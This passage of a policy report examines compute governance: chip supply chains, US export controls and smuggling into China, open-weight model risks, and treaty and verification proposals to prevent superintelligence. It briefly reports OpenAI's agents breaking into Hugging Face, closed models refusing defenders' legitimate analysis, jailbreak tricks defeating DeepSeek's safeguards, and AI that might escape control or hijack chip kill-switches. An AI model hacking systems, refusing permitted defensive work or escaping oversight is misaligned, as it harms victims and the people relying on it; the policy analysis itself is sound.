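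These properties matter most at the frontier. Between 2010 and early 2023, the compute used to train notable AI systems doubled about every six months, much faster than chips got cheaper, so developers had to buy more chips and house them in very visible buildings.

### From lithography machines to data centres

Chipmaking depends on lithography machines, which use light to print circuits on silicon. The finest circuits need extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML in the Netherlands sells machines that use it. TSMC in Taiwan uses these machines to make most of the world's advanced AI chips. Each chip also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory that supply data fast enough to keep the processor busy.

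The table covers the chain from there to the finished data centre. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a chip that first shipped in 2022. Epoch AI estimated the Nvidia and Huawei figures, and the ownership and location figures come from its *Geopolitics of AI*.

| Stage | Leading suppliers or owners | Scale or share |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography | ASML | Only supplier |
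| Making advanced AI chips | TSMC | Large majority |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | Almost all production outside China |
| Chip design | Nvidia | 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, against Huawei's 0.9 million |
| Ownership | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle | 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025 |
| Location | United States | 72% of AI compute since 2022, against about 10% in China |

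Nvidia has serious competition outside China. Broadcom, which supplies the chips that Google designs, shipped about two million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, twice as many as in the second, according to Epoch AI.

A government can intervene at any of these stages. Controls on lithography machines involve very few sellers but take years to affect the supply of chips. Controls on finished chips work sooner, but officials have to track millions of small, valuable objects and everyone who resells them.

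### Controls on chips and computing

An export control makes it illegal to sell something abroad without a government licence. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues these licences. It began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. The rules also cover many chips that foreign factories make with American technology, so the United States can restrict sales of chips made in Taiwan.

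The US government has changed which chips China may buy several times. Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, to comply with the rules, but the government restricted that too from April to July 2025. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security began judging licence applications for the more powerful H200 case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. Each H200 must pass through the United States for inspection, where the government collects a 25% duty, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*. The Institute for Progress' *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimated that the new policy could allow up to a million chips into China. Nvidia's two newer generations, Blackwell and Rubin, remained off limits.

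A company that can't buy a chip may still be able to rent one in another country. Until November 2026 American rules generally allowed Chinese customers to rent chips abroad. In May BIS (2026) told exporters that companies with headquarters in China needed licences wherever they operated, and always had. It was unclear whether Chinese AI companies had already obtained Blackwell chips through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia (Quartz, 2026).

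BIS (2026) said that a new rule, in force since 19 November, would stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the existing restrictions. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere in the world will provide a large amount of computing to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed that accounts for numerical precision. That is about 750 H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*. Data centres that share work over a network count as one.

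The rule depends on suppliers asking data centres who their customers are and who owns those customers. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that if a data centre won't say, the supplier must presume that the use is prohibited. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need licences too, with an exception for American companies that report their shipments. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* had argued that the government could not enforce its existing policies without such checks.

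Export controls do not restrain domestic developers, but some governments set reporting thresholds for them based on the number of operations in a training run. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then notify regulators, test the model and report serious incidents. A California law imposes similar transparency duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Regulators can use a threshold to decide which models to examine, but a model that crosses it isn't necessarily dangerous.

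Sastry and colleagues also discuss more intrusive controls that would work through the chips. A chip could need a digital licence that a regulator renews periodically, or it could refuse to join a large cluster without permission. Several parties might each hold part of the key to a very large training run, just as some nuclear weapons need more than one person to unlock them. But an attacker or a misaligned AI system might take over a mechanism for disabling chips remotely, and whoever held the keys would have great power over the economy. Sastry and colleagues think such measures may be justified only if the expected harm from AI is extremely high.

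### Controls on weights and outputs

Developers can make a model's weights harder to steal by encrypting them in storage, limiting which employees and machines can read them, and capping the amount of data that leaves the servers, so that nobody can send out a file of hundreds of gigabytes unnoticed. The weights still can't be completely sealed off, because many machines must load them to serve customers. Keeping out a well-funded intelligence service is also much harder than keeping out ordinary criminals.

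The value of securing a model's weights depends on how soon someone else releases a similar model. If an open-weight model matches a closed one after four to ten months, as has usually happened, even perfect security keeps the capability exclusive for only that long. Security matters more when the leading developer has made an advance that nobody else can reproduce.

The United States briefly had an export control on some model weights, as part of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. The government never enforced that rule, and the November 2026 rule removed the control on weights, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The government tightened its control of chips on the same day.

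Distillation is harder to prevent than theft because the follower needs only the outputs that paying customers receive. A developer can hide the model's reasoning, verify customers' identities, and look for groups of accounts that send unusual numbers of systematic questions. These measures inconvenience honest customers, some of whom also send millions of questions. If only one developer adopts them, the follower may switch to a competitor's model.

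The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, a policy proposal from October 2026, reports that Chinese laboratories used fraudulent accounts to distil American models and then released the results as open weights. It says the leading American laboratories want to share information about such attacks and have asked Congress to protect them from antitrust law if they do. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has said that Moonshot distilled Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3. If he is right, information from one of the most closely guarded models reached the public within months without anyone stealing its weights. His accusation doesn't establish how much of Kimi K3's ability came from distillation and how much from Moonshot's own work.

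### How many chips China has obtained

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought chips equivalent to about 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate equals about a third of all the AI compute in China and 3% of the world's.

Epoch AI estimated this figure in two ways. The first starts with chips that have allegedly gone missing outside China. Prosecutors and journalists had identified cases covering almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, about half of them in one indictment of employees of the server maker Supermicro. Epoch reduced this number because some allegations may be wrong and some chips may not have arrived. It then scaled the result up, assuming that investigators had detected about a quarter of all diversion (with a range of 10% to 80%), which gave a central estimate of 530,000.

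The second calculation starts with the market inside China, where selling the chips is legal. Epoch multiplied the probable number of sellers by the number of chips each might sell in a year, then added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. This gave about 700,000 chips.

The agreement between the two estimates is limited evidence that they are accurate, because a few cases appear in both and each relies on a guess about what investigators missed. Epoch based its detection rate partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud. Trade statistics provide a separate check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

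Legal chip sales to China have been small compared with what Chinese companies might have bought. Nvidia sold them $2.4 billion of licensed chips in the quarter that ended in October 2026, then announced, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping them, as The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reported. The Chinese government has also kept chips out. It restricted imports of the H20 after Washington had allowed them again, and told Chinese companies to avoid Nvidia's products to help domestic suppliers, according to The Decoder's *U.S. blocks Nvidia's downsized AI chip*. Some of the shortage is therefore due to Beijing's own policy rather than American controls.

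China's own production is still far too small to fill the gap. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Huawei's strongest chip has about half the arithmetic performance of Nvidia's H100. The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which each processor needs. SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm, calculated that China's largest chip manufacturer could make tens of millions of Huawei's processors a year if it made nothing else. But Huawei has been using up a stockpile of foreign HBM. With only Chinese-made HBM, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

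More memory alone would not close Huawei's gap with Nvidia. If Huawei smuggled ten times as much usable high-bandwidth memory in 2028 as Chinese companies supplied, it would still produce only about 11% as much compute as Nvidia. Without extreme ultraviolet machines, Huawei's chip manufacturer can't fit as many transistors on a chip, and Epoch doesn't expect China to make such machines until after 2030. That forecast could be wrong, and the controls give China a strong incentive to make them sooner. Huawei expects its revenue from AI chips to grow from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026*.

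Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that one of Huawei's own data centres, in Inner Mongolia, has the computing power of 81,000 H100s. That is 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

### Why the models are closer than the chips

The controls have affected the quantity of chips in China much more clearly than the capability of Chinese models. This is surprising, given how long a shortage of compute should delay a developer. If the compute needed to train a given model falls by a factor of *r* each year, a developer with only 1/*k* of what it needs should have to wait ln *k* / ln *r* years.

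The United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China. An older estimate is that better algorithms make the same amount of compute 2.5 times as effective each year. At that rate, having one-seventh of the compute would put China about two years behind. Yet the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, are usually only four to ten months behind the leading models.

Part of the explanation is that a country's total compute is a poor guide to the largest training run one company can carry out. According to one forecast for 2026, China would acquire enough compute during the year to train about six models on the scale of Grok 4 at the same time. A company can put most of its chips into one important model if it gives up, for example, additional experiments or millions of extra customers. Distillation and published research also let followers skip some of the leaders' work,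 so the formula overestimates the delay for a developer that can copy.

Chinese companies may also have trained their models on chips that the controls were supposed to deny them. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* describes a study of the weights of leading Chinese models, which found numerical patterns suggesting that their developers trained them on Blackwell chips. The patterns can't show whether the chips were in China or in a rented data centre abroad, where using them might have been legal at the time. But if the developers did use Blackwell chips, the success of their models is poor evidence that developers can do without advanced chips.

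Nobody can observe how good Chinese models would be without the controls. They might match the best American models, or they might be only slightly better than they are now. The president of Tencent, one of the largest Chinese technology companies, said that the November rule "sets everyone back in China", which suggests that rented chips had been important. The rule is too recent to have affected any measurement of the lag.

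Limiting the number of chips a country can get may also affect its use of AI more than its ability to invent it. Most AI compute goes into running models, so a country with few chips can run fewer copies of a model, even if it has trained a very good one. That might limit how much AI could speed up its research or how many attacks it could carry out at once. Comparing chips by raw computing power overstates the advantage here too, because running a model often depends more on memory speed than on arithmetic speed. Epoch calculates that Huawei's best chip may offer as much memory speed per dollar as one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, assuming Huawei charges about $20,000 for it.

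### How long can a threshold work?

Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10²⁶ operations to train today and a law covers every training run of at least that size. If better algorithms cut the requirement by a factor of 2.5 each year, the same capability will need about 6 × 10²⁴ operations in three years, a sixteenth of the threshold. Lawmakers could keep lowering the threshold, but they would have to regulate more and more developers, many of them with harmless models. If they instead raised it to keep pace with the largest new models, the law would miss the older capability just as it became cheap to train.

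Existing thresholds miss some important models. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 falls below the European threshold, despite coming close to GPT-5 in general ability, and that GPT-5 itself would fall below California's. European regulators can also designate models below the threshold as posing systemic risk, so they depend less on it.

A system's abilities also depend on how much computation it uses after training. Sastry and colleagues point out that a smaller model can sometimes match a larger one by generating many possible answers and choosing among them. In those cases, a count of training operations understates what the system can do. But an actor who relies on heavy computation when running a model still needs a lot of chips, which is an advantage for compute governance.

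A third difficulty would arise if developers could efficiently spread one training run over many smaller data centres, which are harder to find and to tell apart from ordinary ones. The November rule partly covers this by counting linked data centres together. The leading developers still concentrate their chips, though. The size of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI, which suggests that keeping many chips in one place still has a considerable advantage.

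Some dangerous systems may never need much compute. Sastry and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein shapes better than people can and took far less compute to train than a leading language model. People who use an existing model need even less, as AISI showed by running cheap simulated attacks with open-weight models. Rules aimed at large clusters would not detect spending on that scale. Sastry and colleagues also recommend exempting small-scale computing from regulation, to protect privacy and avoid burdening ordinary users.

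They conclude that each year a model of a given ability can be trained with less, cheaper and more scattered compute, which makes compute somewhat harder to govern. Controls may therefore do more to delay a capability's spread than to prevent it. By the same formula, cutting an actor's compute tenfold would delay it by about two and a half years if the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 2.5 a year, but by only ten months if it falls by a factor of 16.

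Compute controls are more likely to work at the frontier, as long as the largest investors stay ahead, because governments can find and regulate the few developers there. The controls are therefore more promising for limiting how many actors can build the first system that might escape human control than for permanently keeping a known, harmful skill from everyone.

### The dispute over open weights

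These controls do little once a developer publishes a model's weights. In July 2026, after reports that the US government might restrict access to Chinese open-weight models, supporters of open weights defended them in a letter and a joint statement. OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell closed models, had given policymakers their own views on the Chinese models, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026).

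The case for restricting model weights is that their release can't be undone and users can often remove the safeguards. Some models have weak safeguards to begin with. In a 2025 US government evaluation cited by the Manhattan Institute, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used common tricks, compared with 8% for the American models. Open-weight models don't have to be that permissive. On a related test of whether outsiders could hijack a model, OpenAI's open-weight model did as well as or better than DeepSeek's.

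Supporters of open models point to competition, privacy and scrutiny. Any company with servers can host an open model, which pushes prices down towards the cost of computing, and a hospital can run one without sending its records to anyone. Outside researchers can examine the weights, as they did when they looked for signs of training on Blackwell chips. Even so, it may be impossible to verify that a model contains no hidden malicious instructions.

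Open models can also help defenders. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing AI models. When Hugging Face's staff asked leading closed models to help analyse the attack, the models' safeguards blocked the requests. The staff finished the analysis with GLM-5.2, an open model.

In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) accepts that open weights pose special risks but argues that an American ban would make them worse, because the rest of the world would still want cheap models it could modify and Chinese companies would supply ones with weaker safeguards. He wants the US government to commit tens of billions of dollars to buying open models that meet standards for performance and safety. He also thinks American researchers could find ways to remove dangerous abilities before release and to build guardrails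 that users can't easily strip out. They could then share those methods with China.

Hedlin is probably right that a ban in one country would achieve little while others kept releasing similar models. But releasing safer American models, as he proposes, wouldn't necessarily reduce misuse. Ordinary customers might switch to them, but someone planning an attack could still choose the most dangerous model available. His proposal would reduce that danger mainly if Chinese developers adopted the new methods, or if competition led them to release fewer models.

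The Manhattan Institute proposes giving laboratories antitrust protection to cooperate against theft and distillation, on the condition that they release capable open-weight versions of their models on a regular schedule, after independent evaluators have judged the risks. The released models would need to be good enough to compete with Chinese ones but safe enough to publish, and the institute admits that the range of models meeting both conditions may be narrow.

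How much risk a new open model adds depends largely on what people can already download. A model that is no more useful to an attacker than existing open models adds little risk, while the first one that can help an amateur make a pathogen could add a great deal. A regulator could therefore allow most releases and concentrate on those that would give the public a dangerous ability for the first time. But the least cautious capable developer in any country determines when the public gets that ability, as in the unilateralist's curse, so a national rule can delay access only until a developer elsewhere releases a model that has it.

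Restrictions imposed after a model is released can still make it less convenient to use. They can stop cloud companies from hosting it, which matters because the largest models need expensive hardware. *Sovereign by necessity?* advises governments that depend on open models to keep lawful copies of the weights, and enough computing power to run them, in case they lose access. Anyone who wants to misuse a model can prepare in the same way.

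## Could governments agree to stop, and detect a cheat?

A rule in one country can't bind a developer in another, so several writers have proposed that governments limit AI together. Most of their proposals aim to prevent artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI much better than people at every kind of intellectual work. Some rely on a detailed treaty, and others on states' fear of what their rivals would do.

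### A treaty, a cap and a threat

The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that Yudkowsky helped to found. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty that the United States and China would lead. The two governments would form an executive council on which each has a veto. A technical body under the council would track chips, send inspectors and propose changes to the limits. For training runs, the limits are:

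- above 10²⁴ operations, nobody may train a new model;
- above 10²³ operations, nobody may train an existing model further;
- between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, a developer must report the run in advance, open its code and data to inspection, and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site;
- below 10²² operations, developers need no permission.

The highest limit on training, 10²⁴ operations, is well below the frontier. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 took about six times as much compute. People could keep using today's models, but nobody could train another of that size. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. A cluster of 16 running at half its maximum speed would take about four years to reach the limit.

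Governments would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the treaty harder to verify. Countries outside the treaty could not buy AI chips. A country that tried to build superintelligence would face sanctions first, and members could then take stronger measures to disrupt the project. Unauthorised training above the limits would count as an attempt to build superintelligence, so nobody would have to prove the developer's intent.

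Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, proposes looser limits in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He would cap training at 10²⁷ operations, which is a thousand times MIRI's limit and about twice Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. He would also limit the speed at which a system runs to 10²⁰ operations per second, roughly that of 100,000 H100s at full speed. Developers would have to account for their compute, and chips would have security features to enforce the caps. Makers of systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence would be strictly liable for harm, so victims would not have to prove negligence. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) predates both proposals. It was an early draft, based partly on the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention.

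Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, think that states will restrain one another even without a treaty. A rival that builds a vastly more powerful AI threatens a state's survival if it keeps control of the AI, and everyone's survival if it loses control. They therefore expect states to disable any project that threatens to give one of them dominance, and the prospect of being disabled to discourage anyone from starting such a project. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

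| | MIRI's treaty | Aguirre's caps | Deterrence by sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must take part | The United States and China, then nearly every country | Countries with large amounts of AI compute | Rival states able to watch and sabotage one another |
| What they rule out | Training above 10²⁴ operations, and research towards superintelligence | Training above 10²⁷ operations, and very fast systems | A bid for dominance through AI |
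| How they find a breach | Chip tracking, inspections, interviews and intelligence | Compute accounts and chip security features | Intelligence |
| What follows | Sanctions, then disruption | Legal penalties and liability | Sabotage, then possibly military attack |

MIRI's treaty needs the most agreement because Scher and colleagues think anything less would only gain time. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the most advanced Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused but let everyone else continue, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

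### Is sabotage a substitute for a treaty?

Deterrence by sabotage has the advantage of needing no negotiation. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, think it may happen by default. They describe how a state could start with cyberattacks and secretly corrupting a rival's model, then escalate to destroying data centres or the factories that supply them. They cite as precedents the Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear programme and American cyber operations against the programmes of Iran and North Korea. These precedents are mixed evidence, since North Korea still built nuclear weapons.

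Deterrence through the threat of sabotage is stable only if each side can see what the other is doing and can stop it. *Against racing to AGI* favours deterrence over racing because each side slows the other down, but warns that better security could make covert sabotage impossible. A state that could no longer use cyberattacks would have to threaten missile strikes. Securing model weights, though useful against theft, could therefore make this kind of deterrence more dangerous.

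False alarms are another difficulty. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the world has 1,000 innocent data centres, each with a 1% chance per month of looking suspicious. That produces ten false alarms a month on average. If there is also one secret project, with a 10% chance per month of being noticed, only about one alarm in a hundred is real. Under a treaty, an inspector can visit the site and find out. A state that relies on sabotage has to investigate from outside, and may attack an innocent site.

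Sabotage also targets states that seek dominance. It does little about a careless company with a modest data centre or a group that has downloaded a model, unless their government stops them.

### Why a treaty now?

Someone can accept that superintelligence would be dangerous and still doubt that MIRI's treaty is the right response. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued that it would be dangerous in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), the policy also depends on the claims that a treaty is the best way to prevent catastrophe and that governments must adopt it now, which the book argues for much less fully.

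Scher and colleagues give reasons for acting early. Nobody can reliably predict which training run will produce a dangerous system. Once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control who runs it as well as who trains the next one, which takes far more intrusive measures. While governments wait, chips spread and states may build secret facilities.

These arguments support an early treaty, but they also show how quickly the draft could go out of date. It dates from November 2025 and was meant to be sufficient "if implemented today". A limit on new training would not stop people from running an open-weight model with strong hacking skills, such as GLM-5.3, which came out in August 2026. They could also train it further on an unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s for almost five months before reaching the draft's limit of 10²³ operations. A treaty signed now would need rules for existing models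 that a treaty signed a few years earlier could have omitted.

### How inspectors could check

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide verification into mechanisms on the chip, devices outside it, and methods that rely on people. They find that states could eventually use six largely independent approaches, though many of the technologies still have to be built or tested against determined cheats. The table covers these approaches and the older methods that states would use alongside them.

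| Layer | What it can reveal | What it can miss | Does it exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared sites and training runs | What developers admit to | Whatever they leave out | Partly, under national laws |
| Chip counts | How much compute a country has bought | Smuggled chips and old stock | Sales records exist, but no shared register |
| Satellite and power data | Large data centres | Small or disguised sites, and what the chips are computing | Yes |
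| Devices attached to chips or cables | Whether the work matches the records | Undeclared sites | Mostly as designs |
| Mechanisms on the chip | Where a chip is and what it is doing | Older chips, and chips that someone has altered | Early versions |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Secret work and its purpose | Projects with loyal or frightened staff | In some countries, but no international scheme |
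| National intelligence | Hidden sites, purchases and messages | Well-guarded projects | Yes |

The hardest part of detecting a cheat is finding out what a known data centre is computing without reading its customers' private data. Suppose a company claims its chips spent March answering questions from customers. It could keep sealed records of the programs it ran and what they produced. Inspectors would choose stretches of these records at random and rerun them on machines that both sides trust. If 1% of the stretches were false, checking 300 would have about a 95% chance of exposing at least one, because the chance of missing them all is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%.

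Other devices could check that the records leave nothing out. A sensor on the power supply can show how busy the chips were. A tap on the network can measure how much data the servers exchanged. Servers usually exchange far more data when training one large model together than when answering separate questions. Neither device needs to reveal the content of the work. Scher and colleagues expect that inspectors will need continuous physical access to the chips until such methods are reliable.

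None of this helps with a data centre that inspectors don't know about. One per cent of the chips that Epoch AI thinks smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025, running at half speed for a year, could perform about 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times MIRI's limit. They would draw roughly eight megawatts, not counting cooling, which is too little to stand out from ordinary industrial sites. Scher and colleagues want governments to locate existing chips as well as track new ones, because the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total.

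A secret project would need researchers as well as chips, and researchers can be harder to hide. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the research their proposal would restrict. A government could notice if several of them disappeared into a secret project, and any of them might report it. They would be less likely to do so in a state that could punish their families.

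### How long could a project stay hidden?

Suppose that a secret project has a 10% chance of discovery each month, regardless of what happened before. That chance could come from one good method or several weaker ones, since three independent methods with a 3.5% chance each would give about 10%. The project stays hidden for *m* months with probability 0.9ᵐ. Discovery is useful only if it leaves time to act, so the last column of this table assumes other governments need six months to respond.

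| Length of project | Chance that it stays hidden throughout | Chance that others find out too late or never |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 8% | 15% |
| 12 months | 28% | 53% |
| 6 months | 53% | 100% |

A short project is therefore much harder to stop than a long one, even if inspectors are equally good at finding both. The chance that a project escapes detection also rises with the number of states that cheat. If five states independently tried a 24-month project, there would be a 34% chance that at least one stayed hidden throughout.

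Scher and colleagues want to restrict research as well as training, because research can shorten a hidden training project and so give inspectors less time to find it. They cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a project that would take 24 months on a particular hidden cluster would take eight months if it started a year later, and less than three if it started a year after that. If inspectors had a 10% chance of discovering the project each month, its chance of staying hidden would rise from 8% to 43% and then to 75%. To keep that chance at 8% for the eight-month project, inspectors would need a 27% chance of discovering it each month.

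The same trend would undermine the limit on small clusters. After about four years, 16 H100s could do in two weeks what would have taken them four years at the start. Aguirre's higher caps would have the same problem. His training limit is a thousand times MIRI's, but that difference equals only about six years of progress at that rate.

Progress can also come in jumps. According to the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the operations needed by a factor of about seven. A similar jump would cut a 24-month project to just over three months, perhaps before anyone outside the project knew of the advance.

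The threefold rate may be too pessimistic for a world with a treaty. Researchers achieved it while getting more chips every year, and they often had to test their ideas at large scale. A ban on large training runs would probably slow the discovery of better methods even without direct limits on research. Nobody knows by how much, so a treaty without those limits would rely on a guess about the slowdown.

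### What it would cost in liberty

Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they argue that the alternative is worse, because if methods kept improving, governments would eventually have to monitor consumer computers. Scher and colleagues think this monitoring may be impossible and would be wrong in any case.

Restricting research would still be a serious intrusion. The draft's definition of the methods behind frontier models includes ways of selecting training text and dividing it into pieces, which are ordinary topics for a student. Officials would interview researchers and decide which results they could publish. The treaty would exempt safe applications such as self-driving cars and medical technology, but someone would have to judge whether an idea for a medical model also helped build a more general one.

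The limits on training would also apply to small organisations. A training run of 10²² operations takes about 5,600 hours on a single H100 at half speed, or two weeks on 16. If a chip costs $2.50 an hour to rent, the run costs about $14,000. A university in Brazil that wanted to do a slightly larger run would need permission from both American and Chinese inspectors, either of whom could refuse.

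These powers could encourage authoritarian government. Scher and colleagues accept that someone could misuse them, but think that continuing as now is more dangerous because just one to ten people might control an obedient superintelligence. They point out that governments already inspect nuclear facilities and restrict publication of some nuclear research. To guard against misuse, they suggest keeping the powers narrow, operating openly and sharing control among several countries.

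Their comparison is fair if superintelligence is close and would otherwise be built. If it is decades away, people would give up some freedom now to avoid a danger that might never have arrived in their lifetimes. The draft also has no end date. Its restrictions would last until the governments that hold the powers were satisfied that researchers had solved alignment, and the only two governments sure of a seat on the council have the most to gain from keeping those powers. A treaty that expired unless members renewed it would reduce the risk of restrictions lasting longer than necessary, but it would also give every member a regular opportunity to leave.

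### What governments have agreed so far

By early December 2026 the United States and China had agreed to talk about dangerous AI, but not to limit how powerful it becomes. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), an American delegation came to their first talks, in Switzerland in 2024, to discuss runaway AI, but the Chinese delegation dismissed the subject as academic and turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, said that China naturally regards any American proposal for limits as a trap. But in November 2024 the two governments agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

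The Trump administration had shown little interest in continuing the talks, but it began to explore an emergency channel in 2026 after Anthropic's model Mythos Preview alarmed officials in both countries. In September Trump and Xi agreed to set one up, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Paul Triolo, an analyst of Chinese technology policy, explained in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then need to agree on which incidents to share. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought these modest results might already be close to the most that relations between the two countries would allow.

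The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Before the meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Afterwards he said Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xi also called for coordination to keep AI under human control. But the same day Trump opposed global rules that could constrain the technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

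Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported that the meeting took place three days after Washington published its new rule on renting chips abroad, which Chinese ministries condemned. The rule may slow Chinese developers, but it also fits the suspicion Sullivan described, which makes Beijing less likely to accept any later American proposal for a joint limit.

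MIRI's plan would begin with transparency and confidence-building and reach a full halt in stages, so the alert channel and the exchange of testing methods could be early steps towards it. But they would also make sense for two countries that intend to keep racing and only want to avoid an accidental war. Shared rules for checking chips would be better evidence that a limit was coming.

### Pressure for a slowdown

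Some of the pressure for an agreement comes from inside AI companies. In July 2026 more than 1,000 scientists at leading AI companies warned that AI development might accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control it, according to a statement by Senator Bernie Sanders quoted in NDTV's *Bernie Sanders' New Bill Can Send OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs To Jail* (2026). In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for placing outside evaluators in AI companies, coordination across the industry and global cooperation. Later that month the heads of two leading AI companies told the UN Security Council that they were willing to slow down and wanted governments to agree on safety rules, according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026).

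The day before, Trump had told the UN General Assembly, "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in," according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September, covers internal controls and outside auditors. It is voluntary, unenforceable in court, and includes no agreement with another country.

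A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Offenders could go to prison for up to 20 years. The bill would also make seeking international agreements against superintelligence American policy, as Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* explains. Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) judged it unlikely to pass in the Republican Congress of the time. The Republicans lost ground in November's midterm elections, but Trump can still veto the bill. MIRI estimates that if the United States paused without China, Chinese developers would catch up in only a few months.

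On 30 November OpenAI proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were good enough before passing each threshold, and the first threshold would depend on whether they could still monitor what a model was doing. OpenAI suggests defining the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. The proposal builds on a November essay by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

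A developer can't get around a limit on perplexity by finding a more efficient training method, as it could with a limit on training operations, because perplexity is measured on the trained model. But inspectors need access to the model to measure it, so it's useless for finding a secret project. They would also need test text that no developer had trained on, and the score may not reflect abilities that a model gains from later training or from using tools. Perplexity could work as a threshold for developers who have already agreed to inspections, while governments use chip counts and intelligence to look for secret projects.

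### What middle powers could add

Britain is trying to build an agreement without waiting for the United States and China to lead. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the G20, a group of the largest economies, to sign a "Manchester compact" on AI in November 2027, according to La Nación's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) reports that the compact would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks. These measures would not stop anyone from building a more powerful model.

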